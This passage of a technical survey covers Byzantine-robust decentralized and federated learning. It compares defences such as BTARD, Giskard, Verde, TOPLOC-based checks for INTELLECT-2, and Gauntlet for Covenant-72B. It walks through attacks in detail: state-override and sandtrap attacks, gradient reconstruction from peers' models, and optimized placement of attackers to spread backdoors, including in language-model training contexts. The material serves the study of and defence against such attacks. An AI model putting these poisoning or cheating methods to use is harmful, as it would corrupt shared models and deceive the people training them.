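In the original, non-robust form of epidemic learning, each peer chose whom to send its model to, so a Byzantine peer could send one to everybody. If 100 of 1,000 peers are Byzantine and each honest peer sends its model to 15 others, an honest peer receives about 13.5 honest models per step and up to 100 Byzantine ones. If each peer instead requests models from 15 others it chooses, it accepts only one reply from each and ignores everything else. A Byzantine peer can't raise its chance of being chosen by flooding the network.

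Byzantine nodes can still refuse to answer. In a synchronous network, the peer notices when no answer arrives by the deadline. The paper leaves the asynchronous case open.

Uniform sampling also requires a complete list of the peers. *SecureCyclon* (2023) points out that nodes in very large, changing networks can't keep such a list up to date, so they rely on peer-sampling protocols, in which nodes pass on other nodes' addresses. Malicious nodes can use these protocols to promote one another. According to *AUPE* (2026), one earlier defence, BASALT, becomes less effective once more than 20% of the nodes are Byzantine. RPEL is sensitive to the resulting sampling bias. If Byzantine peers raised their share of the replies from 10% to 20%, samples of 30 would lose their honest majority about nine times in the 200-step example, instead of almost never.

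### A ring with noisy links

*FedSharp* (Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues, 2026) arranges the peers in a ring. They train one after another, and each sends its model to the next 2f peers. Every peer receives 2f models, at least f of them from honest peers. With 100 peers and f = 33, a round takes 6,600 transfers, compared with 9,900 if every peer sent its model to every other. The saving is modest, and traffic still grows with the square of the number of peers if f grows in proportion.

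FedSharp is designed for wireless links that add random noise to every model. The noise builds up as models travel around the ring. A Byzantine peer can exploit this by sending roughly the average of the honest models, which is less noisy than any honest peer's model. Peers that pick the model with the lowest loss on their own data therefore tend to pick the attacker's. FedSharp first discards models that differ from the others mainly in a single parameter. It then averages the f remaining models with the lowest loss, which cancels much of the noise.

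With 33 Byzantine peers at random positions, FedSharp reached 93.5–94.9% accuracy on MNIST and 32.8–48.8% on CIFAR-10. Basil, an earlier ring method that selects a single model, reached 29.4–38.1% on MNIST and 10.0–30.5% on CIFAR-10. Much of this difference is not due to Byzantine peers, since Basil also deteriorated with noise but no attack. Sinha and colleagues ran each test once and tried only two attacks: random vectors, and a large change to one parameter, which the screening step is designed to detect.

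### Aggregating models that nobody may see

In RPEL, each peer's model is sent to strangers, who may be able to reconstruct some of that peer's training data. Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise. Roughly, adding or removing one peer's data can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so a smaller ε means more privacy. If each peer adds noise to its own model, the honest models spread out and Byzantine ones become harder to filter out. *Giskard* avoids this by hiding the individual models with cryptography and adding noise only to combined results.

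Giskard computes an approximate coordinate-wise median by repeatedly halving a search range. For each parameter:

1. A top committee announces the midpoint of the current range.
2. Each peer answers 1 if its own value is at or below the midpoint, and 0 if not. It splits the answer into secret shares, one for each member of a small committee. A few shares reveal nothing, but enough of them together determine the answer.
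3. The committee checks that the hidden answer b is 0 or 1 by computing b(1 − b), which must be zero. It then adds up the answers of all its peers without seeing any of them.
4. The committees pass their hidden sums up a tree to the top committee.
5. The top committee adds noise, reveals the total and keeps the half of the range that appears to contain the median.

A Byzantine peer can change each total by at most one, however extreme its value. The honest gradients in the first example were 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. With one Byzantine peer added and no privacy noise, the search ends between 1.0 and 1.1, give or take half the final range, even if the Byzantine peer gives inconsistent answers at different midpoints.

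The protocol assumes a synchronous network in which fewer than a quarter of all peers are Byzantine. The same limit applies to each committee, so the peers choose committees at random and make them large enough that the risk of one exceeding the limit is about one in a trillion. The adversary must choose which peers to corrupt before this draw. Because the committees stay the same throughout training, an adversary who could corrupt peers later might target the top committee.

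The researchers calculated the costs by counting the numbers that each part of their implementation exchanges, not by running a large network. With 10% Byzantine peers, the busiest peer sends and receives 392 GB in a network of 1,000 peers and 1.99 TB in a network of a million. Its traffic grows only 5.1 times when the number of peers grows a thousandfold, compared with about 572 times if a single committee does all the work. But with 20% Byzantine peers, its traffic in a network of a million rises to 3.09 PB, because committees must be much larger when the Byzantine share is close to a quarter.

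These amounts are for finding the median of a single number in ten search steps. By the paper's formula, the amount of data is proportional to the number of parameters. For a model with a million parameters, the busiest of 1,000 peers would handle about 392 petabytes per training step. Generating the noise accounts for 89.5% of the data in the largest network, so giving up privacy would help, but not nearly enough. Giskard solves the problem of growing networks but requires far too much data transfer for training neural networks.

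Privacy is also harder to protect in larger models, because each parameter adds more noisy counts. For a million parameters, 100 training steps and ε = 10, the paper's formula gives the noise in each count a standard deviation of about 18,000. That much noise would be tolerable with a million peers, but with 10,000 it would obscure their answers.

The accuracy tests simulated the aggregation without encryption. With 100 peers, 25 of them Byzantine (one more than the protocol allows), and no privacy noise, Giskard's median reached 97% accuracy on MNIST under the "fall of empires" attack when peers' data were nearly identical, but only 18% when the data were extremely different. In a test with 11,850 peers, 24% of them Byzantine, adding noise after aggregation gave higher accuracy than adding it to each peer's update in 11 of 12 settings. Under sign flipping at ε = 10, accuracy was about 91%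 with noise added after aggregation, about 56 percentage points higher than with noise on each update. Under "fall of empires" at ε = 100, the accuracies were 63.1% and 16.0%, respectively, but the formal privacy guarantee is practically meaningless at that ε.

The table compares the three methods with MoNNA, which uses all-to-all exchange. The message counts are for 1,000 peers, 100 of them Byzantine.

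| | Main assumptions | Byzantine share tolerated | Messages per step | Most peers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoNNA | Signatures; any message delays | Under 1/5 | 999,000 models | 26 |
| RPEL | Synchronous network; uniform random samples | Under 1/8 of every sample (proof); up to 44% (tests) | 30,000 models, if s = 30 | 100 |
| FedSharp | Ring; authenticated senders; Byzantine peers placed at random | 33% (tests only) | 200,000 models | 100 |
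| Giskard | Synchronous network; public keys; victims chosen in advance | Under 1/4 | Secret shares, up to 392 GB per peer for each parameter | 11,850, without encryption |

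## Can peers check each other's work instead of filtering it?

The methods so far compare each vector with the others, so they can confuse attackers with honest peers who have unusual data. Recomputation avoids this problem. If everyone knows the model, the batch and the code, any peer can check whether a gradient is correct by computing it again. The peers can then ban whoever sent a wrong one.

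In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021) built a training method on this idea called BTARD, for Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce. It assumes that peers sign their messages, notice when a message misses its deadline, and can each read the whole training set.

### One step of BTARD

All peers hold the same model. In each step, they do the following:

1. Each peer computes a gradient on a batch that a public random seed selects.
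2. It cuts the gradient into n parts and broadcasts a hash of each part. The hashes commit the peer to this gradient, because any later change would contradict them.
3. It sends part 1 to peer 1, part 2 to peer 2, and so on.
4. Each peer combines the n versions of its own part with a robust rule, broadcasts a hash of the result, and sends the result to everyone.
5. The peers jointly generate a random number and use it to test each other's aggregation.
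6. The same number selects m validators and m targets. Each validator recomputes its target's gradient instead of computing one of its own for the next step.
7. If the hashes don't match, the validator accuses the target. All the other peers repeat the calculation, then ban the target if the accusation is true and the accuser if it is false.

Splitting up the aggregation saves a lot of traffic. With 100 peers and ResNet18, each peer uploads about 89 MB per step, compared with 4.4 GB if it sent its whole gradient to everyone. The broadcasts add traffic that grows with the square of the number of peers. With 100 peers, each one receives 10,000 hashes of gradient parts, or 0.3 MB. With 1,000 peers, each one receives 32 MB of hashes, which is no longer negligible next to a 44.7 MB gradient.

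To generate the random number, each peer chooses a random string and broadcasts its hash. Once all the hashes have arrived, the peers reveal their strings and combine them. No peer can control the result, because none can change its string after seeing the others. A peer could still withhold its string to avoid an unfavorable result, but the others then ban it and start again. The peers generate the number only after committing to their gradients, so an attacker can't know in advance which steps are safe to attack.

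The robust rule is CenteredClip, which comes from Karimireddy and colleagues' work on momentum. Its result x satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g_i-x)\,\min\Big\{1,\frac{\tau}{\|g_i-x\|}\Big\}=0,$$

where τ is the clipping length. With a very large τ the result is the mean, and with a very small τ it approaches the geometric median. For the gradients 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 100 and τ = 1, the result is 1.3. The honest differences from 1.3 add up to −1, and the clipped difference from 100 is +1.

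This equation also lets peers test an aggregator without collecting all its inputs. They turn the random number into a random direction z, and each peer broadcasts the inner product of z with its own clipped difference. If the aggregator's result is correct, these products add up to zero. If the aggregator in the example had returned 2 instead of 1.3, the clipped differences would add up to −2.7. When the result has many coordinates, a wrong one passes only if the clipped differences add up to a vector perpendicular to z. The aggregator can't plan for this because it committed to its result before anyone knew z. An accomplice can report a false product to bring the total back to zero, but a validator who recomputes the accomplice's gradient will notice, and the peers then ban both the accomplice and the aggregator.

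Some violations leave no public evidence, such as when a Byzantine peer fails to send data to one recipient. The recipient can then remove the sender, but must leave too. Each use of this procedure removes at least one Byzantine peer and at most one honest one. If seven of 16 peers are Byzantine, at most six of the remaining 14 are Byzantine after one use, a slightly smaller share.

### How long does a cheater last?

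A validator checks a given peer with probability m/n, and the check works only if the validator is honest. If a fraction δ of peers is Byzantine, each wrong gradient gets its sender banned with probability about m(1 − δ)/n, so a cheater sends about n/(m(1 − δ)) wrong gradients on average before being banned. The table gives exact values, which account for the rule that no peer validates itself.

| Peers | Byzantine | Validators per step | Chance of a ban per wrong gradient | Average number sent before a ban | Number after which a ban is 99% certain |
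|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 | 1 | 3.8% | 27 | 121 |
| 16 | 7 | 2 | 7.5% | 13 | 60 |
| 64 | 31 | 4 | 3.3% | 31 | 139 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.9% | 110 | 505 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 9.1% | 11 | 49 |

The size of the network hardly matters if the same share of peers act as validators. Cheating less often doesn't help an attacker much either, because an attacker who cheats every tenth step lasts ten times as long but sends the same number of wrong gradients on average. In the first row, if all seven attackers cheat every step, the peers need about 37 steps on average to ban them all.

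### BTARD under attack

Gorbunov and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 16 peers, seven of them Byzantine. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps, then attacked at every step until the other peers had banned them all, usually in fewer than 150 steps. With strong clipping and one validator, training recovered from every attack except "a little is enough", which required two validators, or an eighth of the total computation. Without an attack, strong clipping lowered the final accuracy by 0.6%. CenteredClip and the two medians, run on a trusted server, failed under most of the attacks, but these methods can't ban peers, so all seven attackers remained until the end of training.

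The researchers also trained ALBERT-large, a language model, on 16 machines, seven of them attackers. The loss rose sharply under some attacks, but recovering took much less time than training from scratch to the same point. They left out "a little is enough", the hardest attack in the CIFAR-10 tests, because the attackers would have needed an extra exchange in every step. Robust aggregation made each step less than 4% longer, even during an attack. A test with 64 machines, 31 of them Byzantine, gave similar results, but it covered only two attacks with one run each.

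### Why the damage does not last

For non-convex losses, the number of steps that BTARD needs to bring the squared gradient norm down to ε² is of the order of

$$\frac{L\Delta_0}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{L\Delta_0}{\varepsilon^4}+\frac{f}{m}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where Δ₀ is the gap between the starting loss and a lower bound on the loss. Only the last term comes from Byzantine peers. As ε shrinks, the middle term grows faster, and that term is there even if everyone is honest. High precision therefore costs about the same with attackers as without them. Each attacker can send only a limited number of wrong gradients before its ban, and each of these does limited harm, so the total damage is finite. A filter that never bans anyone leaves the attackers in place for the whole run.

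The theorem requires that at most about 10% of the peers are Byzantine, far fewer than the 44% in the experiments. It also assumes that honest peers know how many attackers are active in each step. Without that knowledge, the last term is n times as large. (The proof puts the chance of detection at m/n or more, which ignores Byzantine validators, but correcting this changes only a constant.)

Shared data is essential because it lets validators repeat a computation and gives all honest peers the same loss, which avoids the lasting error of order (f/n)ζ². Bans alone would not remove that error. If J, the peer with unusual data in the earlier example, published its data, others could confirm that its gradients follow from the data, but not that the data is genuine. BTARD therefore suits groups that train a language model on public text, but hospitals with private records can't use it.

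### Repeating a computation exactly

BTARD compares hashes, so an honest validator has to reproduce a gradient down to the last bit. That is hard when peers have different graphics processors, which may add numbers in different orders. In the ALBERT experiments with 16 machines, every machine had the same type of graphics processor.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for a client who pays others to run a training job. Its software library, RepOps, performs additions in the same order on all hardware. Training a language model with a billion parameters took 67% longer with RepOps on an A100 processor and 374% longer on a slower T4. RepOps supports only 32-bit arithmetic and one graphics processor per machine, whereas training large models requires many.

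With exact reproducibility, the client can give the same job to several providers and needs only one of them to be honest. If two providers return different models, a referee finds the first point where they diverged:

1. Both send hashes of their models at, say, ten points during training. The referee finds the first hash that differs, and the providers repeat that stretch with more closely spaced hashes. For a run of 1,000 steps, three rounds of this identify a single step.
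2. Both send hashes of every operation within that step, and the referee finds the first operation with different results.
3. If both started that operation from the same inputs, the referee performs it and sees who is wrong.

Refereeing takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, so the client can do it. No honest majority is necessary, because the correct answer doesn't depend on how many providers give it. But if all the providers collude on the same wrong result, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. If a fifth of all providers were colluding, two chosen at random would both be dishonest 4% of the time, and four would all be dishonest 0.16% of the time. Every additional provider repeats the whole job, so two providers using RepOps on A100s do about 3.3 times the ordinary amount of computation. Arun and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof,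 which would need only one provider, takes at least 10,000 times the original computation.

### INTELLECT-2: checking text instead of gradients

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model of the same name, with 32 billion parameters, that the company Prime Intellect trained by reinforcement learning. Volunteers' machines ran the model on mathematics and programming problems, and a trusted cluster updated it to reinforce the successful attempts. The volunteers' machines did about 4.5 times as much computation as the cluster but never sent a gradient.

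Generated text is much easier to check than training. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but a validator can process a finished text all at once, up to 100 times faster. The validators use a method called TOPLOC. While generating text, a worker records a fingerprint of the model's internal values. A validator then recalculates the fingerprint and compares the two. The comparison tolerates small rounding differences, so the machines don't need identical arithmetic. *TOPLOC* (2025) reports that the fingerprint takes up 258 bytes per 32 tokens. In its tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

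The validators also checked that a worker hadn't picked easy problems or stopped early to save effort. Producing the fingerprints slowed workers by about 1%, and checking a random sample of the submissions usually took less than a minute. A worker who failed a check lost its place in the pool and paid a penalty.

A worker could apparently pass these checks by generating text honestly and then reporting a wrong answer as correct. The workers themselves ran the tests on the generated programs, and the validators checked that the reported rewards were within the permitted range. None of the checks that Jaghouar and colleagues list repeats the tests.

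### Gauntlet and Covenant-72B: paying for useful updates

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, let anyone contribute updates to the model itself. Their system, Gauntlet, runs on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people in its own token for contributing machine learning models and evaluating those of others, as *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) explains. Gauntlet doesn't require peers to perform a prescribed computation. A validator measures how much each update Δ improves the model on a random sample of data D:

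$$\text{score}=L(\theta,D)-L(\theta-\beta\Delta,D).$$

L is the loss, and β is smaller than the learning rate. This lets peers use more data or better settings, which would count as cheating under exact recomputation.

Peers might also copy someone else's update. To catch this, the validator assigns each peer its own data and checks whether the peer's update improves the model more on that data than on a random sample, which a copied update usually doesn't do. Simpler checks test whether the update arrived on time and has the right format, and whether the peer's model is up to date.

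In a 20,000-round run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the validators scored five peers per round, and training used updates from the 15 peers with the best records. The resulting model did about as well on three standard tests as one trained conventionally for the same number of steps. Before averaging, the system scales all updates to the same length so that none can dominate. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a peer can still do harm with a single bad update before its rating falls, or through behaviour the score doesn't detect. A backdoor, for example, might hardly affect the loss on ordinary text. Their simulations covered a peer that used extra data and one that fell three steps behind, neither of which was an attacker.

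The same system coordinated a much larger run, which *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes as the largest collaborative training run over the internet so far. The peers trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each peer needed at least eight B200 graphics processors. In each round, a peer trained alone for 20 minutes, then uploaded its update, compressed more than 146-fold. Exchanging updates took 70 seconds, so the processors were busy about 94.5% of the time.

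On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and the validator selected 16.9 of them. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 65.6% for Llama-2-70B, an older model that Meta trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored lower than Llama-2-70B on some other tests, such as HellaSwag (80.6% against 84.3%). These results show that the system works with strangers who are paid to be useful, but they don't measure what a determined attacker could do.

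| | What the check covers | Who checks | Cost | What participants still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTARD | Gradients and aggregation | Random peers | 1/16 to 1/8 of the computation in tests | That identities are genuine |
| Verde | The whole computation | Rival providers and a referee | At least double the computation, plus the cost of exact arithmetic | The referee, and one provider |
| INTELLECT-2 | Generated text | Trusted validators | About 1% for workers, plus validation | Training cluster, validators, weight servers, coordinator |
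| Gauntlet, 1.2B run | Effect on the loss | Validators with a deposit | Loss tests for five peers per round | The validator with the largest deposit, Bittensor, cloud storage |
| Covenant-72B | Effect on the loss | A validator | Loss tests on small batches for some peers | The validator, Bittensor, Cloudflare's storage |

In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator with the largest deposit chose the 15 contributors and supplied the model to newcomers. Lidin and colleagues say that future versions could decentralize both tasks. For now, a Byzantine validator in that position could exclude honest peers and select its accomplices.

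### One attacker with many names

Every bound on f assumes that an attacker can't create additional nodes. On the open internet, one person can register many times, which is known as a Sybil attack. If 20 honest peers use a protocol that tolerates fewer than a third Byzantine nodes, a single attacker with ten identities voids the guarantee. Counting nodes therefore doesn't protect an open system, which has to limit something that an attacker can't multiply as easily.

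One solution is to accept only approved participants, as groups did when they trained two earlier models, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, over the internet. This brings back a trusted party, who decides whom to admit.

Another option is to require a deposit, or stake. If votes count in proportion to stake, an attacker gains nothing by splitting a deposit among many names, and the limit on f becomes a limit on the attacker's share of the total stake. Stakes also make cheating expensive. If validators check one submission in ten, a cheater who saves a dollar on each will lose money on average once the penalty exceeds ten dollars. This discourages people who cheat for profit, but an attacker who wants to damage the model may be willing to pay the penalty.

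Gauntlet uses rewards for a similar purpose. A peer's reward grows with the square of the gap between its score and the lowest score, so a person with ten processors should earn more by combining them than by registering ten weak peers. One peer that scores 10 above the lowest has a weight of 100, while ten peers that each score 1 above it have a combined weight of 10. Again, this influences only people who want the money.

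The third solution is proof of work. In an extension of BTARD, a newcomer computes gradients that the others check but don't use. It becomes a full member only after random validators have approved T of them, and a single wrong gradient gets it banned. Suppose an attacker has one processor and divides its time equally between two identities. With T = 10, each identity passes with probability 1/1024, whereas a single identity using the whole processor always passes. The number of identities an attacker can keep is therefore roughly proportional to its computing power, and the limit on f becomes a limit on the attacker's share of all the processors.

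Gorbunov and colleagues call this extension a heuristic, and their convergence theorem doesn't cover it. Byzantine validators can approve each other without doing any work and use the time they save to run more identities. Attackers can also rejoin under a new name after each ban by completing the trial period again, so there is no longer a limit on the total number of wrong gradients they can send.

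Outsiders also cannot easily tell how many people take part. At least 70 identifiers contributed to Covenant-72B. Lidin and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the number of participants, because identifiers can change hands. But one participant may also hold several identifiers, so the number of participants could be lower.

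## Does removing the server make learning safer?

A central server is a single point of failure and of control. If it crashes, training stops, and an attacker who takes it over controls every user's model. *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022) notes that this control also makes it much easier to reconstruct users' private data.

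Whether removing the server makes learning safer depends on how many Byzantine peers the protocol that replaces it can tolerate. Suppose ten organizations train a model, and each machine has an independent 5% chance of being compromised. With a server, the system fails at least 5% of the time, because the server may be compromised. Ten peers using a protocol that tolerates three Byzantine peers, such as RB-TM, fail about 0.1% of the time. With minimum-diameter averaging, which tolerates one Byzantine peer out of ten, they fail 8.6% of the time, so they would be better off with the server. If all the machines run the same vulnerable software, they are more likely to be compromised together, and the advantage of peers shrinks further.

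### Messages tailored to each victim

Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023) argue in *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?* that peers are always less robust than users of an honest server. On a sparse graph, an attacker is one of a few neighbours instead of one of n users, so it has more influence on each victim. It can also see individual models and send each neighbour a different message.

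The state-override attack uses these advantages to replace a victim's model with one the attacker chooses. Suppose a victim averages four models, three of them honest with values 1, 2 and 3. To bring the average to 0, the attacker sends −6. Another neighbour has honest inputs of 2, 3 and 7, so the attacker sends it −12. A worker could do the same to a server that takes plain averages, but it would have to know the other workers' inputs, which a server normally doesn't reveal. The sandtrap attack uses the same cancellation on one victim, which then learns nothing from its neighbours, while the attacker sends the other peers ordinary-looking models.

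Raynal and colleagues tested both attacks on MNIST against ClippedGossip, which they call by its earlier name, Self-Centered Clipping. Eight honest peers, each with different digits, and one attacker formed either a torus, where everyone has four neighbours, or a dumbbell. With a fixed clipping radius of 1, the honest peers reached these accuracies after 300 epochs:

| | Torus | Dumbbell |
|---|---|---|
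| No attack | 87.0% | 80.8% |
| State override | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Sandtrap, victim | 9.2% | 9.0% |
| Sandtrap, other honest peers | 49.4% | 35.3% |

The state-override attack replaced every honest model with an all-zero model within 150 epochs, and it worked even faster with the theoretical clipping radius. That radius depends on the distances between honest models. The attack increased those distances, which at first made the radius up to 1,000 times as large as in normal training.

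Raynal and colleagues state that their set-up meets all the assumptions behind ClippedGossip, but this appears to be wrong. The attacker holds between a sixth and a quarter of each neighbour's weight, whereas the original theorem allows at most about 3%. The graphs are also too poorly connected for any algorithm to have a guarantee based on b and μ₂. Such a guarantee requires 2b < μ₂, and here 2b is 2. If the torus is the usual three-by-three grid, the honest peers have μ₂ = 2, and on the dumbbell μ₂ is at most 1 because a single peer connects the two halves. The experiments show how badly training can fail beyond these limits, but not that ClippedGossip fails within them. They also did not include LEARN, MoNNA or BTARD.

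The most direct defence is a broadcast protocol that prevents equivocation, so that all neighbours accept the same vector from the attacker. The attacker then can't cancel different inputs for different victims, and the Dissensus and Spectral Heterogeneity attacks can't push neighbours in different directions. Peers still need a robust aggregation rule, because the attacker can read its neighbours' models and choose the single vector that does the most harm. Making everyone commit to a model before seeing the others helps only partly, because Pasquini and colleagues found that an attacker can achieve comparable results with models from the previous round.

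Denser graphs help too. Raynal and colleagues kept the attacker's number of links constant and added links among eight honest peers that took plain averages. Under the Dissensus attack, the honest models were farthest apart on a ring and closest together when all honest peers were linked to each other. But full connection brings back all-to-all traffic.

Even on a complete graph, an attacker could exploit plain averaging by sending each peer a slightly noisy copy of that peer's own model, which reduced accuracy below that of a server-based system under a similar attack. With robust aggregation, however, the attack had no visible effect, and accuracy was extremely close to the server's. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that peers are always less robust. The argument does show that an honest server can match any rule that peers can run, since it receives everyone's updates and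 can apply the same rule. But it doesn't cover a dishonest server, which is the reason for removing the server.

### What peers can learn about each other's data

Pasquini and colleagues dispute advocates' common claim that peer-to-peer learning protects privacy because nobody collects everyone's updates. A curious peer sees each neighbour's model separately, whereas a curious user in ordinary federated learning sees only the combined model.

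Those models reveal more about their owners' data than a combined model does. In a chain of peers who take plain averages, the neighbour's latest update has a weight of 1/2 in the first peer's model, while an update from the fifth peer has a weight of only 1/54 by the time it arrives. Each model therefore mainly reflects the data of its owner and a few nearby peers. In tests on three image datasets, until the peers' models converged, attackers could tell whether an image was in a peer's training set more accurately than they could with a server.

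More links reduce this problem but create another. Suppose a victim averages its own model with those of an attacker and a third peer. If the values are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.7, the victim starts the next step at 1.3 and then sends out 1.25. If the attacker is also linked to the third peer, it knows all three values and can work out that the victim moved by −0.05. With a learning rate of 0.1, the victim's gradient was 0.5. Pasquini and colleagues used this method to recover exact gradients, from which they reconstructed recognizable training images. An attacker linked to everyone can do this to every peer, so it can see what a curious server would see.

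Defences against Byzantine peers can make the leak worse. Clipping limits what a peer takes from its neighbours, so the peer's model depends more on its own data. An active attacker can increase this dependence by sending a victim's own updates back to it. This echo attack roughly quadrupled the victim's generalization error, the gap between its accuracy on its training data and on new data.

The standard protection is secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of several updates. Two cooperating attackers can defeat it on a graph. One obtains the sum for a group that includes the victim, the other obtains the sum for the same group without the victim, and the difference is the victim's update. Secure aggregation also doesn't limit Byzantine inputs. Giskard's private median does, but it is impractical for neural networks. Differential privacy works with any graph,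 but peers with few neighbours must each add more noise for the same protection.

Ji, Heusdens and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*, reached the opposite conclusion by making a different assumption about the server. They measured leakage as mutual information, which is the amount that an attacker's observations reveal about an honest node's gradient. Averaged over all honest nodes, they found this order:

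1. A curious server that sees every update leaks the most.
2. Peers without secure aggregation leak less, unless the graph is complete.
3. Peers with secure aggregation leak less still.
4. A trusted server with secure aggregation leaks the least, although peers with secure aggregation match it on a complete graph.

Ji and colleagues confirmed the order by reconstructing images in a ten-node system in which the attacker had four neighbours. They also criticized the membership test that Pasquini and colleagues had used, because a second test of the same kind gave inconsistent results.

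Much of the disagreement is about whether to assume the server is honest. Pasquini and colleagues compare a curious peer with a curious user of an honest server, while Ji and colleagues compare a curious peer with a curious server. The risk also depends on how many machines can observe a user. If each machine has an independent 5% chance of being curious, a server exposes a given user 5% of the time. A peer with four neighbours has at least one curious neighbour 18.5% of the time, though a curious server exposes every user at once.

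The calculation by Ji and colleagues also assumes that, without secure aggregation, an attacker learns nothing about peers it isn't linked to. *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (2024) shows that an attacker can learn about these peers too. Every message in gossip is a known mixture of the peers' private values, so an attacker can collect messages over several rounds and solve the resulting equations. The graph alone determines which peers are exposed, so the peers could check their exposure before training. These results concern protocols based on averaging. *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* (2024) argues that decentralized learning can have privacy advantages when peers use a different family of protocols, based on distributed optimization.

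### The same attackers in different places

An attacker who can choose which peers to compromise will choose the most useful ones. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, measured how much this matters. They score a set of Byzantine nodes by its total influence on the honest nodes over T rounds of gossip:

$$\Phi_T=\frac1h\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\ \sum_{k\ \text{Byzantine}}(W^t)_{ik}.$$

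W is the matrix of gossip weights, and $(W^t)_{ik}$ is the weight that a message from node k has at node i after t rounds. The score depends only on the graph, so an attacker can compare placements without training anything. It also accounts for overlap in the peers that attackers reach. Two well-connected attackers in the same neighbourhood may reach fewer peers in total than two less connected ones far apart.

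The main tests used 50 peers, five of them Byzantine, on six kinds of sparse graph. In one test, the attackers planted a backdoor that made models misclassify any image with a particular mark. Another test used the robust method BALANCE, with four attackers among 20 nodes, and compared the attackers' placement in BALANCE's original evaluation with an optimized placement. The table gives the backdoor's average success rate on honest peers' models.

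| Aggregation and graph | Comparison placement | Optimized placement |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, ring of cliques | 38.6% (random) | 44.0% |
| Plain averaging, dense core with a sparse edge | 17.0% (random) | 60.6% |
| BALANCE, random graph | 39.2% (original) | 99.8% |
| BALANCE, ring | 16.0% (original) | 82.4% |

The backdoor sometimes spread more under BALANCE than under plain averaging. Gabrielli and Tolomei suggest that filtering can increase the relative weight of malicious models that stay within the threshold. In their experiments, the attackers know the whole graph, which never changes, and the task is MNIST with similar data on every peer. The percentages may not carry over to other tasks, but testing one arbitrary placement of attackers can't establish how many a sparse network withstands.

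The placement of attackers matters on a sparse graph, but not on a complete one, where a bound such as n > 3f covers every choice of f attackers. Suppose four of the 20 peers on a ring are Byzantine. If they are side by side, the 16 honest peers still form a connected chain. If they are evenly spaced, they cut the honest peers into four groups that can communicate only through attackers. Both placements have the same f, and the same b because no honest peer has more than one Byzantine neighbour, but μ₂ falls to zero in the second. Anyone who relies on a guarantee for a sparse graph should therefore calculate b and μ₂ for the worst set of peers an attacker could capture. RPEL's random sampling avoids this problem.

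Counting attackers can also be misleading when some participants have more weight than others. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested aggregation rules on medical data from real hospitals, using a central server. One of the six hospitals in a skin-lesion dataset held 53.4% of the training images. If the server weights hospitals by the size of their data, that hospital alone determines the weighted median. A system that nominally tolerates one Byzantine hospital fails if that hospital is the largest.

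### Who gets filtered out?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede that filtering outliers may discard "minorities with vastly diverging views" and call for research on this conflict between inclusivity and robustness.

Suppose ten clinics train a model, and only one of them treats patients with a rare disease. One of the model's parameters matters only for recognizing that disease. The clinic that treats the disease reports a gradient of −1 for this parameter, and the other nine report 0. Plain averaging gives −0.1, so the model slowly learns to recognize the disease. A trimmed mean with f = 1 discards the −1 and returns 0 at every step, so the model never learns to recognize it. A rule that kept the −1 would also have to keep it if a Byzantine clinic had invented the patients. This conflict leads to the lower bound on the error from heterogeneity.

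Malkani measured the effect on three medical datasets, each with four to six hospitals or regions. Unweighted versions of the medians, the trimmed mean and centered clipping gave the least influence to whichever participant sent the most unusual updates. In the heart-disease data, this was the smallest hospital, a Swiss one with 6% of the training data. In the other two datasets, larger participants tended to lose influence, so these rules don't consistently favour larger participants.

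A filter that wrongly excludes an honest hospital can do more harm than the attacks it is meant to stop. Malkani compared runs in which the largest hospital attacked with runs in which it was absent. Under the unweighted rules, its absence lowered accuracy on the heart-disease data by 15.0 to 19.1 percentage points, while the attack itself changed accuracy by between −2.6 and +0.3 points. On the skin-lesion data, the absence lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4 points and the attack lowered it by a further 2.3 to 3.8.

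*FUSE* (2026) measures how often filters reject the 20% of honest submissions with the highest loss, which come from the participants whom the current model serves worst. An existing filter based on update length rejected 22.2–35.7% of these, and up to 91.7% under the attack that affected it most, while catching only 61.1–68.6% of Byzantine submissions. The paper's new method rejected at most 9.7% of the high-loss honest submissions and usually caught over 85% of the Byzantine ones, but it could not separate the two groups under the "a little is enough" attack on a news dataset. Better filters can reduce the harm to honest participants with rare data, but they can't identify an attacker who behaves exactly like one.

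Noise added for privacy makes it harder to separate honest updates from malicious ones. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes how this noise can make honest updates about rare types of network attack overlap with malicious updates, which makes the honest ones hard to preserve when updates are combined by taking a median.

All these measurements come from systems with a server, but He and colleagues saw peers on a dumbbell graph ignore honest, unusual models in the same way. Peers do have one advantage with a method such as MoNNA. Each peer always includes its own model in the average, so its rare data still affects that model even if all the other peers discard it.

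### Backdoors and other harm that the average hides

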